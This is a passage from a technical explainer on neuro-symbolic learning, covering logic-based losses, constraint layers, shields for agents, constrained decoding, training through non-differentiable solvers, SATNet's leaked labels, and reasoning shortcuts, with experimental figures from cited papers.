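DL2 has no operation for NOT, so it rewrites "not (*x* ≤ *y*)" as *y* < *x*. If a network scores an image 0.7 for "cat" and 0.4 for "animal", the constraint cat ≤ animal has a loss of 0.3, and training lowers the "cat" score and raises the "animal" score. This loss equals 1 minus the Łukasiewicz truth value of "cat implies animal".

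**Neural probabilistic soft logic**, or NeuPSL, gives each rule a weight λ and defines a probability distribution over all fuzzy interpretations ω:

*p*(ω) ∝ exp(Σ λᵢ · φᵢ(ω))

Here φᵢ(ω) is the Łukasiewicz truth of rule *i*. Logic Tensor Networks evaluate the rules only at the interpretation the network outputs, whereas NeuPSL can select a different interpretation that satisfies the rules better. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* formulates this inference as a constrained quadratic program, a well-understood kind of optimization problem, and derives gradients for training from it. The rules affect predictions as well as training, but other evidence can outweigh a rule with a finite weight.

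### Gradients that vanish or mislead

Van Krieken and colleagues worked out the derivatives of the common operators and found many of them "highly unsuitable" for learning. The problem is worst for "for all", which combines many truth values. With Łukasiewicz operators, *n* values give a gradient only if their average exceeds (*n* − 1)/*n*. Only 1/*n*! of all possible inputs qualify, which is one in 120 for five objects and one in 3.6 million for ten. Gödel's minimum always gives a gradient, but only to the object with the lowest truth value. That object may be an exception to the rule, such as a raven covered in red paint when the rule is "all ravens are black". *Time to Reason* (2026) finds the same two defects in rules about time, where "always" replaces "for all" and the objects are time steps.

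The product operator has a milder problem. The derivative of *a* · *b* with respect to *a* is *b*, and vice versa, so when both values are low, both gradients are small even though both values should increase. Taking the logarithm turns the product over all objects into a sum of log *x* terms, each with derivative 1/*x*, which is largest where the rule is least satisfied.

Implication is harder because there are two ways to repair it. If the network reports a raven that isn't black, training can make the object blacker or less of a raven. Most things in the world are neither ravens nor black, so the second correction is usually right. Suppose the network gives an object 0.1 for "raven" and 0 for "black". The table shows how true each operator makes "raven implies black", and how strongly its gradient pushes on the two predictions:

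| Implication | Formula | Truth | Push to raise "black" | Push to lower "raven" | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 if *a* ≤ *c*, otherwise *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90.5% |
| Goguen | 1 if *a* ≤ *c*, otherwise *c*/*a* | 0 | 10 | 0 | 93.6% |
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − *a*, *c*) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 95.7% |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − *a* + *c*, 1) | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 96.0% |
| Reichenbach | 1 − *a* + *a* · *c* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 96.3% |

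The Goguen implication pushes hardest to blacken an object that is almost certainly not a raven. Gödel's never lowers "raven" at all.

The last column comes from an experiment on handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images. Van Krieken and colleagues added rules such as "if *x* is a 3 and *y* is the same digit, then *y* is a 3", and varied only the implication. The network reached 95.2% without any rules, so adding them with the Gödel or Goguen implication made it worse. Only 5% of the Gödel implication's push on conclusions went to true ones, compared with 73% for Reichenbach's.

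No single logic was best in every role. Using the Łukasiewicz operator for "for all" cut accuracy to 78.2%, while the logarithm of the product gave 96.3%. For AND and OR, which combine only a few values, Łukasiewicz operators reached 97.0% in a related task, while the Gödel and product operators fell to about 20%. The best result, 98.0%, came from a mixture of operators that no longer obeys the usual laws of logic. The rules helped, but a purely neural method, Ladder Networks, had already reached 98.9% with 100 labelled images.

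In several set-ups the gradient from the rules vanished throughout training, and the network scored 95.2%, the same as it would have without them. A designer could easily miss this, because training appears to work normally. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) proposes replacing the operators entirely with a logic built from operations already common in statistics and machine learning. It argues that connectives should be differentiable and strictly increasing in every input, which minimum and maximum are not.

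### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

Even with good gradients, the rule is only one term in the loss, so training can leave some violations in place if that improves the fit to the labels. The penalty measures violations only on the training data and, like semantic loss, applies only during training. Marra and colleagues therefore distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it.

A fuzzy loss can also reach its optimum while the rule is broken. In the coffee example, the Łukasiewicz truth is 1, so the penalty is zero. But a system that reports only statements above 0.5 would report happiness but neither coffee nor a publication.

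### Semantic probabilistic layers

Ahmed and colleagues enforce a constraint by replacing the network's last layer. For an input *x* and a possible set of labels *y*, the new layer computes

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y* | *x*) · *c*(*x*, *y*) / *Z*(*x*)

The factor *q* is a probability distribution that depends on the network, *c* is 1 if the labels satisfy the constraint and 0 if they don't, and *Z* rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the network gives "cat" 0.6 and "animal" 0.5, independently, and the constraint is that every cat is an animal:

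| Labels | *q* | *c* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, animal | 0.3 | 1 | 0.43 |
| cat, not animal | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| not cat, animal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| not cat, not animal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.29 |

*Z*, the probability that the constraint holds, is 0.7. Semantic loss would penalize the network for putting the other 0.3 on label combinations that violate the constraint, but only the layer removes that probability. The layer then outputs a high-probability combination that satisfies the constraint. It doesn't have to treat the labels as independent, because *q* can be a mixture of several distributions.

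Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The network had to mark the minimum-weight path across a 12 × 12 grid, from the top left corner to the bottom right.

| Last layer | Valid paths | Exactly the cheapest path | Individual labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.9% | 55.0% | 97.7% |
| Ordinary, trained with semantic loss | 61.2% | 59.4% | 97.7% |
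| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 78.2% | 96.3% |

The ordinary network predicted almost every cell correctly, but over 40% of its paths were invalid because one wrong cell can break a path. The new layer predicted slightly fewer cells correctly but always produced a valid path. When its path differed from the labelled one, it was often another route with a similar total weight.

The constraint must be a propositional formula that a compiler can turn into a circuit of manageable size. Evaluating the layer takes time proportional to the product of the sizes of that circuit and the circuit for *q*, if the two have compatible structures. The constraint circuit can be enormous. Ahmed and colleagues report a size of 10¹⁰ for the Warcraft grid.

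### Shields for agents

A *shield* is a symbolic component that sits between an agent and its environment. It receives a description of the current situation and the agent's proposed action, tests the action against a specification, and then allows it, blocks it or substitutes a safe one. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield can also work during training, when an agent that learns by trial and error would otherwise have to try dangerous actions to find out that they are dangerous.

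The shield must check that each action leaves at least one safe continuation, not only that the next moment is safe. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the shield intervenes only when a collision is one step away, every available action is unsafe. To check further ahead, the shield needs a model of how the car and its surroundings behave.

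Looking further ahead takes more computation. With five possible actions per step, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps, before counting what other road users might do. A clever algorithm need not try them all, but Marra and colleagues warn that longer horizons can make the computation substantially harder.

The guarantee also depends on perception. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand. In 10,000 encounters where the agent would have driven on, the shield will fail to intervene about ten times, even though its logic is correct. If the agent and the shield use the same detector, the agent will tend to choose the wrong action in the same cases where the shield can't correct it. A designer who accounts for this uncertainty can promise only that a violation is unlikely.

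### Constrained decoding

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Constrained decoding* rejects any token that would make it impossible to complete a valid text. Most constrained decoding systems enforce a grammar, which can ensure balanced brackets but can't express, for instance, that every variable has the right type. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to rules about what a program means.

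One of their examples is a sum of odd numbers with an even total. Suppose the model has written `1+2`. If it next proposes `+`, ChopChop rejects the token, because the even number 2 would then be final. It accepts another `2`, since the text could still become `1+221`. To decide this, it works through four steps:

1. Build a representation of every program that could begin with the text so far. There are usually infinitely many, but a finite structure with loops can describe them all.
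2. Apply the user's *pruners*, functions that remove programs that break a rule, such as those containing an even number.
3. Check whether any program is left.
4. If none is, go back one token and sample a different one.

ChopChop also checks the finished program before returning it. This check alone guarantees that every returned program satisfies the constraint, even if the earlier steps miss some dead ends. The pruner does miss some for TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, because exact pruning is impossible there.

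Nagy and colleagues gave three language models 72 TypeScript tasks at five sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is), making 360 runs per model. A run succeeded if the program compiled:

| Model | Unconstrained | With ChopChop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7b | 214 | 274 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 308 | 339 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 259 | 319 |

An earlier type-checking decoder, which covers more of TypeScript, did even better, with 337 to 351 successes. All three models are small and date from 2023, so a current model would make fewer type errors for a decoder to prevent.

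The guarantee covers every program that ChopChop returns, but the remaining failures show that ChopChop may not return one within the 150-second limit. In one case, without the type check, a model declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop would block the change but not the declaration, which was legal when the model wrote it. The models rarely recovered from such conflicts. They tended to add blank space, comments, or arithmetic nested so deeply that the checker ran out of time.

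For CodeLlama-13B on TypeScript, the overhead was 107 to 173 milliseconds per token, more than the 81 milliseconds the model itself took on average. Nagy and colleagues call the overhead "a very small price to pay". They describe their implementation as relatively unoptimized, so the overhead may fall.

### Whether a symbolic layer makes a system safe

Each of these methods can completely rule out a particular kind of failure, which a loss penalty cannot do. However, a system can satisfy its specification and still be wrong or dangerous.

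A system can satisfy a constraint and still be wrong or useless. A car that never moves satisfies the rule "never hit a pedestrian". One of the TypeScript tasks is to find the next perfect square above a given number, and a function that always returns 0 would compile and count as a success. Ahmed and colleagues also tested their layer on predicting gene functions, where the labels form a hierarchy. On one dataset, all of its predictions respected the hierarchy, but only 3.8% had the full set of labels right. Marra and colleagues also warn that adding incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can make a system perform worse.

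The guarantee is strongest when the specification concerns the output itself. ChopChop checks the program directly, and whether a path on a grid is connected is clear from the path itself. A rule about pedestrians, however, concerns the world, and the shield relies entirely on a network's predictions about it. If that network has learned the wrong meaning for "pedestrian", the shield will enforce the wrong rule.

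When full certification is not feasible, Marra and colleagues suggest bounding the probability of a violation, certifying individual components, or giving guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. They regard the question of when guarantees for the components extend to the whole system as an open research problem.

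## Training a network through a solver that has no gradient

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the fastest path across a map, given the time it takes to cross each cell. Suppose a network must estimate those times from a picture of the terrain, and the training data show only the correct path. The network has to learn the times from errors in the solver's path, but the solver supplies no useful gradient.

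On a map with two routes, a network might predict a travel time of 3 hours for the northern route and 5 for the southern one. The solver then chooses north, while the label says south. Raising the northern prediction to 3.1 or even 4.9 doesn't change the solver's choice, which switches to south only when that prediction exceeds 5. Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues (2019) point out in *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* that the gradient exists almost everywhere but is zero, so it can't guide training.

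Weighted model counting avoids this by adding up all possible readings, which often takes too much computation. The methods below are intended to provide a training signal with less computation.

### Calling the solver twice

Vlastelica and colleagues run the solver a second time on costs that they have deliberately altered. Write the solver's answer *y* as (1, 0) for north and (0, 1) for south. Their algorithm, *black-box differentiation*, works as follows:

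1. Run the solver on the predicted costs *w* = (3, 5). The answer is *y* = (1, 0).
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to the answer. If the loss counts disagreements with the label, *g* is (1, −1): positive for the route that the solver should drop and negative for the one it should choose.
3. Run the solver again on *w* + λ*g*. With λ = 2 the altered costs are (5, 3), and the answer is *y*′ = (0, 1).
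4. Pass (*y*′ − *y*)/λ = (−0.5, 0.5) back to the network as the gradient.

Training moves against the gradient, so the predicted northern cost rises and the southern cost falls. With λ = 0.5, the altered costs would be 3.5 and 4.5, so the solver would still choose north and the gradient would again be zero. A larger λ gives a useful gradient more often, but that gradient reflects the original function less accurately. Vlastelica and colleagues used values of about 10 to 20 and found that the choice mattered little.

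The solver needs no modification. The only mathematical condition is that the total cost be linear in the network's predictions, as it is when the cost of a route is the sum of the predicted costs of its cells. Shortest-path, travelling-salesman and integer-programming problems all meet this condition.

On the Warcraft maps described earlier, a network trained this way found a minimum-cost path on 96.0% of the 12 × 12 test maps and 94.0% of the 30 × 30 maps. An ordinary network that predicted the path directly scored 23.0% and 0%, although it had fitted almost all the training maps. The semantic probabilistic layer guarantees a connected path, but not a minimum-cost one. Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees both for the costs it is given, so the network only has to learn the terrain costs.

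In another experiment, the network received the flags of up to 40 countries, and the label was the shortest tour of their capitals. The network placed each capital on a globe, and a solver then computed the tour. The tour was entirely correct in 96.7% of tests with 40 flags. The network also learned roughly where the capitals lie, up to a rotation of the globe, although no label gave a location.

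*Implicit MLE* (Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi, 2021) introduced **I-MLE**, which adds random noise to the predictions. It uses the same noise in both solver calls and takes the difference between the two answers as the gradient. The noise helps because it makes the average answer change gradually as the predictions change. With costs of 3 and 5, the noise occasionally makes the southern route look cheaper, and it does so more often as the costs get closer. Averaging over *S* noise samples takes 2*S* solver calls. Without noise, the method reduces to black-box differentiation.

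The two methods tied at 95.2% on 12 × 12 maps when trained only on the correct paths. An I-MLE variant that also used the true terrain costs in training reached 97.2%, so its advantage may come partly from the extra information. The noise mattered much more in a task without labelled solutions, where one network selected ten words from a beer review and a second predicted the aroma rating from those words. With noise, 48.0% of the selected words matched human annotations, compared with 14.6% without it.

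I-MLE's gradient estimates are biased, but *Preference-Based Gradient Estimation for ML-Guided Approximate Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) notes that they vary much less than those of REINFORCE, the sampling method described earlier. The amount of noise has to be chosen carefully, since gradients from a closely related method become unstable when the noise is too small, according to the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023). The solver must also solve the whole problem on each call, which can take very long if the problem is NP-hard.

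### SATNet: a smooth solver as a network layer

Dijkstra's algorithm has the rules of path-finding built in. Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) designed *SATNet* to learn the rules as well. It builds on MAXSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. A clause is a list of alternatives, such as "cell 1 is not a 5, or cell 2 is not a 5". A matrix *S* can represent a set of clauses, with a row for each clause and a column for each true-or-false variable. An entry is 1 if the variable appears in the clause, −1 if its negation does, and 0 otherwise. SATNet lets the entries be any real numbers and learns them by gradient descent.

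It also replaces each true-or-false variable with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions:

1. Turn each known value into an arrow. Its angle to a fixed "truth" arrow encodes its probability: 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 at a right angle and 0 if they are opposite.
2. Start the unknown arrows in random directions. Turn them one at a time to minimize ⟨*S*ᵀ*S*, *V*ᵀ*V*⟩, where *V* holds all the arrows, until they settle. This expression is a smooth substitute for the number of broken clauses.
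3. Convert the angles of the unknown arrows back into probabilities.
4. For training, run a similar iteration that computes the gradients for both the inputs and *S*.

Wang and colleagues tested SATNet on Sudoku, training it on 9,000 puzzles without giving it the rules. Each board was represented by 729 variables, nine for each of the 81 cells. SATNet solved 98.3% of new puzzles, while the better of two convolutional networks solved 15.1%. The researchers then scrambled the order of the variables, which destroys the visual layout of the board but leaves the logic intact. SATNet still solved 98.3%, and the convolutional networks solved none.

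In *visual Sudoku*, the given digits are images of handwriting. A digit reader passes its predictions to SATNet, and the two train together. This system solved 63.2% of test puzzles. Wang and colleagues put the ceiling at 74.7%, the chance that a reader with 99.2% accuracy gets all of the roughly 36 given digits right (0.992³⁶·² ≈ 0.747). The system appeared to have learned to read digits and play Sudoku at the same time, without labels for the digits in the images, which seemed like a breakthrough.

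### The leak

The system had in fact received those labels. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first published in 2020) traced the leak to how the code computed the loss. The label for each puzzle was the completed board, including the cells given at the start. SATNet copies those cells unchanged from input to output. When the input consists of symbols, the copies are correct and add nothing to the loss. In visual Sudoku, however, the copies are the digit reader's guesses, so the loss compared every guess with the right digit, as in ordinary supervised training of a digit reader.

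Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss and ran everything again with ten random starting points:

| Version of the puzzle | Original loss | Given cells removed |
|---|---|---|
| Digits as symbols | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Digits as images | 11.9% | 0% |

Without the leak, the reader never recognized digits better than chance. Even with it, eight of the ten runs solved no puzzles, so the average was far below the 63.2% that Wang and colleagues had reported. In the two successful runs, the reader learned the digits before SATNet began to solve puzzles.

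SATNet can still learn rules from symbols, but its failure at grounding in this test undermines the assumption that a system will learn its intermediate symbols if every part has a gradient. Chang and colleagues propose a much easier check, in which the solver only has to learn which of ten outputs goes with each digit. Some SATNet configurations did no better than chance on it, although a well-tuned one reached 99%.

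Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, recovered the lost performance by training in stages. An unsupervised network first sorted the digit images into nine groups by shape, with about 95% accuracy. A digit reader then learned to reproduce the groups. The groups could be matched to the digits in 9! = 362,880 ways. To find the right one, Topan and colleagues trained SATNet with a loss that is lowest when some one-to-one matching makes the completed cells agree with their labels. Once the matching was clear, they fixed it and trained the whole system together. The system solved 64.8% of puzzles, this time with no labels for the given digits in the data.

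The method depends on the symbols looking different enough to sort without labels, which is true of handwritten digits but not of many other concepts. Topan and colleagues also observe that if the inputs need labels anyway, programs that have no gradient learn constraints better than SATNet.

A system with no symbolic solver has since done better on SATNet's visual Sudoku data. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) reports that its network solved 93.5% of boards. This exceeds the supposed ceiling of 74.7%, which assumed that each digit had to be read in isolation. A system that uses the whole board can infer that a digit that looks like a 7 must be a 1.

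### Using logic to write the labels

If the rules are already known, the solver can stay outside the gradient computation and produce training labels for the network. In *abductive learning*, which Wang-Zhou Dai and colleagues presented in 2019, logic corrects the network's reading. (Abduction means inferring facts that would explain an observation.) The steps are:

1. The network reads the symbols.
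2. A reasoner checks whether the reading, together with the rules, gives the labelled answer.
3. If it doesn't, the reasoner finds a revised reading that does.
4. The network trains on the revised symbols as if a person had labelled them.

Suppose the network reads two digits as 1 and 2, but the labelled sum is 4. Changing one digit can correct the sum, giving either 1 + 3 or 2 + 2. If the network assigns a higher probability to a 2 in the first image than to a 3 in the second, the reasoner selects 2 + 2, and both images get the label 2. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026) explain in *EM-NeSy* that the network's probabilities only determine which symbols to correct, while the reasoning itself is deterministic. If the images really show a 1 and a 3, the network trains on two wrong labels. Such errors are hard to avoid early in training, when most readings are guesses.

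**EM-NeSy** keeps all the consistent readings and weights them by probability. It adapts expectation maximization, a standard statistical method for data with hidden variables:

1. The network gives a probability *p*(*z*) to each reading *z* of the symbols.
2. In the expectation step, a symbolic program computes *p*(*z* | label), the probability of each reading given the correct answer.
3. In the maximization step, the network trains towards those probabilities as fixed targets, using the loss −Σ *p*(*z* | label) · log *p*(*z*).

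Only the third step needs a gradient, and it involves the network alone. Yet if the second step is exact, Seibt and colleagues prove that the network receives the same gradient as it would from differentiating through the logic. Let *P* be the total probability of the readings that give the correct answer. The derivative of *p* equals *p* times the derivative of log *p*, so

∇(−log *P*) = −(1/*P*) Σ ∇*p*(*z*) = −Σ (*p*(*z*)/*P*) · ∇log *p*(*z*)

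Both sums run over only the correct readings. For these readings, *p*(*z*)/*P* equals *p*(*z* | label), so the last expression is the gradient of the loss in the third step.

The practical gain is that any inference program will do, and the computer needn't store its intermediate steps. Seibt and colleagues tested this on adding two 100-digit numbers, using belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities from column to column and is exact for this task. Training took 8.5 minutes and 36 gigabytes of memory, compared with 36 minutes and 91 gigabytes when they differentiated through the same algorithm. Accuracy was 9.2% and 11.6%, with large variation between runs. (Those figures are less bad than they look. A reader with 99% accuracy would get all 200 digits right only 13% of the time.)

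Seibt and colleagues also tried training on only the most probable reading. On four-digit numbers, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 33.4% and varied greatly between runs. They suspect that the network could not recover from its early mistakes. Abductive learning also commits to one reading, so it may run the same risk.

When exact inference is too slow, EM-NeSy can work from random samples. Seibt and colleagues tested this on "visual Sudoku", which here means the validity check described earlier, not SATNet's puzzle. Hardly any random reading of a grid satisfies all the rules, so they give each sample partial credit for the share of rules it satisfies. On 4 × 4 grids, sampling reached 86.3% accuracy after 1.4 minutes of training, close to the 87.2% that A-NeSI reached in 46 minutes. On 9 × 9 grids, sampling reached only 53.3%, where guessing would give 50%, and belief propagation failed altogether.

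Sampling showed the same weakness on large Warcraft maps. It found the right path on 98.8% of the 12 × 12 maps, compared with 95.3% for I-MLE. On 30 × 30 maps, it averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, while I-MLE averaged 93.4% with hardly any variation.

### Learning the constraints without a solver

Training can also leave out the solver. *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Defresne, Barbe and Schiex, 2023) describes a network that learns, for each pair of positions, a cost for every pair of values they could hold. In Sudoku, two 5s in the same row should have a high cost. The total cost *E*(*y*) of a completed grid *y* is the sum of the costs over all pairs of positions, and the model gives the grid a probability proportional to exp(−*E*(*y*)).

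To compute that probability exactly, one would have to add up all 9⁸¹ possible grids, about 2 × 10⁷⁷. *Pseudo-likelihood* replaces this with many small questions:

1. Take a correctly completed grid and hide one cell.
2. Use the current costs to compute the probability of each of the nine digits in that cell, given the other 80.
3. Do the same for every cell, and adjust the network to make the correct digits more probable.
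4. After training, give the learned costs and a new puzzle to Toulbar2, an exact solver, which finds the grid with the lowest total cost.

Step 3 needs only 81 × 9 = 729 cases per grid. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) calls this "solver-free" learning.

Training with plain pseudo-likelihood can fail to teach a network all the rules of a puzzle like Sudoku. When only one cell is hidden, the other eight cells in its row determine the missing digit. A network that had learned only the rule for rows would therefore predict every digit correctly in training, but it would fail on real puzzles, where most of the row is empty. One remedy is to hide some of the other cells during training.

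Protein design has a similar structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the designer wants a sequence that will fold into a given shape. Defresne, Barbe and Schiex compute features of the shape for each pair of positions, and the network turns these into costs. They suspect that the problem contains hard constraints as well as preferences, because a large amino acid can't fit where space is tight. Unlike an ordinary Sudoku puzzle, a protein design problem has many solutions. Two sequences that are more than 30% similar usually count as having the same fold, but each training example shows only one sequence.

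Defresne and colleagues published a protein-design system based on this approach in 2026. Marra and colleagues write that a designer may want to fix the total charge, the number of times an amino acid appears, or the amino acids at particular positions. A purely neural generator struggles to satisfy several such demands at once. A solver can add them as constraints alongside the learned costs, and the network doesn't need to be retrained. Because training doesn't use the solver, it can handle examples with several thousand interacting amino acids. The final search can still be hard, and its result is optimal only for the costs the network has learned.

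### Choosing between them

| Method | What the designer must supply | Solver work per training example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box differentiation, I-MLE | A solver for the right problem, usually with labelled solutions | 2 calls, or 2 per noise sample | No signal if the altered costs give the same answer |
| SATNet | The number of variables and clauses, and labelled outputs | No exact solver; one smooth iteration forwards and one backwards | Never learns the symbols; depends heavily on settings and starting point |
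| Abductive learning | The rules and the final answer | A search for a consistent reading | A wrong correction becomes a training label |
| EM-NeSy | The rules and the final answer | One inference, or many samples | Training breaks down if the inference is too inaccurate |
| Pseudo-likelihood | The pairs of positions that may interact, and complete solutions | None | Misses rules that others make redundant in training |

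The number of solver calls does not reliably predict training time. On the 12 × 12 Warcraft maps, EM-NeSy ran Dijkstra's algorithm on 50 samples per map but trained in 7 minutes, while I-MLE took 27. Dijkstra's algorithm is very fast on a map of that size. In Vlastelica and colleagues' experiments, the solver took up most of the running time only in the large travelling-salesman problems.

Whether the rules are known matters more. If they are, as in Sudoku, there is little reason to make SATNet learn them from 9,000 puzzles. If nobody can write them down, as with the forces that fold a protein, the choice is between SATNet and pseudo-likelihood. Pseudo-likelihood has the advantage of using an exact solver for the final prediction, but it needs complete solutions to train on.

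## Correct answers from wrongly learned symbols

A network trained only on final answers must learn the symbols without labels for them. It can match inputs to the wrong symbols and still produce the right answer for every training example, which researchers call a *reasoning shortcut*. The failure of SATNet's digit reader without its leaked labels was obvious because the system solved no puzzles. A shortcut is harder to notice because the answers stay correct.

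### Four sums and six ways to read them

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one image at a time and trains on sums alone. The training data contain only four kinds of pair: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. Let *t* be the digit that the network assigns to images of a 0. To get the first sum right, it must read a 6 as 6 − *t*. The second sum then requires it to read a 4 as 4 + *t*, the fourth an 8 as 8 − *t*, and the third a 2 as 2 + *t*. Every reading must lie between 0 and 9, so *t* can be anything from 0 to 5:

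| *t* | Image of 0 | Image of 2 | Image of 4 | Image of 6 | Image of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

All six rows fit the labels perfectly, so nothing in the training labels favors the first. With *t* = 1, for example, the network computes 1 + 5 = 6, 5 + 5 = 10, 3 + 7 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12. But it would give 4 as the sum of 0 and 2.

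More images of the same four kinds would not help, nor would the new pair 0 + 8 = 8, because *t* cancels out. But 0 + 0 = 0 requires 2*t* = 0, as does any other pair of equal digits. The four sums link all five shapes, so one such pair is enough to determine every reading.

Weaker labels leave even more room for wrongly learned symbols. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images of digits, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can satisfy this requirement by reading every image as 0.

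### The general condition

Shortcuts can also occur when the training data includes every possible input. Exclusive-or is true when two inputs differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still labels all four possible pairs correctly, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ. The same swap fails for "and", which is true only for (1, 1). The network would read that pair as (0, 0) and answer "false".

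The general condition follows from writing the system as two steps. Let *g* be the true symbols in an input, β the rule that computes the answer, and α the mapping from the true symbols to the ones the network reports. The correct answer is β(*g*), and the system's answer is β(α(*g*)). The system is right on all the training data if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data

The correct mapping, α(*g*) = *g*, always satisfies this condition. A shortcut exists whenever the network can represent another mapping that does. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) used the condition to write a formula for the number of shortcuts. The formula counts the mappings that the network can represent and that satisfy the condition, then subtracts one for the correct mapping. The result depends on the rule, the combinations of symbols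 in the training data, the network's architecture and any extra terms in the loss.

The number of shortcuts depends heavily on the network's architecture. A network that reads both images together can map any pair to any other pair with the same label. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that if *M* pairs share a label, there are *M*ᴹ ways to do this. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so that sum alone allows 10¹⁰ mappings. Such a network has 15 shortcuts for exclusive-or and 26 for "and". If the same network reads each image separately, exclusive-or has one shortcut and "and" has none.

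*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. The shift by *t* is one such symmetry. Another occurs in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock and the network can rotate all of them.

Designers can check a task for shortcuts before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presented rsbench, a test suite that includes a tool for turning the condition into a logical formula and counting the mappings that satisfy it. With complete data, the tool finds six mappings for an "and" of three inputs, one for each order of the inputs. It finds 24 for exclusive-or, because flipping any two inputs also leaves the answer unchanged. Both counts include the correct mapping. With a single training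 example, the count for exclusive-or rises to 192.

### Pedestrians as red lights

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still makes the car stop exactly when it should, so even training on every possible scene can't reveal the mistake.

Suppose an ambulance reuses the network with a new rule that lets it cross a red light in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians.

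| Scene | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, nobody on the road | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian, no red light | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |

The shortcut also makes explanations wrong, since the car would report stopping for a red light that isn't there. As with a shield, a formal proof about the symbol "pedestrian" would not guarantee the safety of actual pedestrians. The shortcut does no harm, however, if the rule never changes and nobody uses the symbols for anything else.

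Reuse can also damage symbols that the network has already learned correctly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), DeepProbLog learned good symbols on one task and then lost them on the next, because a shortcut fitted the data from both tasks.

### How often training finds a shortcut

Training may not find a shortcut even when one exists. To measure how often it does, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three systems on digit addition with every pair of digits in the data, and collected 30 nearly perfect runs of each. When the network read both images together, it learned a shortcut in 97% of the runs with DeepProbLog, 83% with semantic loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. No run learned a shortcut when the network read the images separately. DeepProbLog's original addition program reads them separately, which helps to explain its success.

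Reading separately is not enough if the data are incomplete. In a second task, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. DeepProbLog scored 85 out of 100 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits. (These are F1 scores, which count both false detections and missed ones. A perfect score is 100, or 1 on the scale that rsbench uses.)

Bortolotti and colleagues ran a wider comparison. They included *concept bottleneck models*, in which a network first predicts named concepts and a simple layer, usually linear, computes the answer from them. ("Concept" is the usual word in this literature for a symbol that a network predicts.) Unlike the other systems, these models received labels for some of the concepts. The comparison also included an ordinary network and one built on CLIP, a pretrained model that links images with text. Each entry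 shows the F1 score for the answers, then for the symbols:

| System | Even and odd sums | Patterns of coloured shapes | Synthetic traffic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 |
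| CLIP-based network | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 |

DeepProbLog shows the clearest example of a shortcut on the sums, where it gets nearly all the answers right while misidentifying nearly all the digits. The symbol scores in the last two rows are less reliable because those networks have no explicit symbols. Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract concepts from the networks' internal activity, and the extraction method adds noise.

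They also tested the traffic systems under the emergency rule. DeepProbLog's score for the correct action fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 0.82 to 0.72. Shortcuts can't explain every such drop, because the ordinary network's score fell from 0.93 to 0.47, and it has no symbols to learn wrongly.

### When the answers determine the symbols

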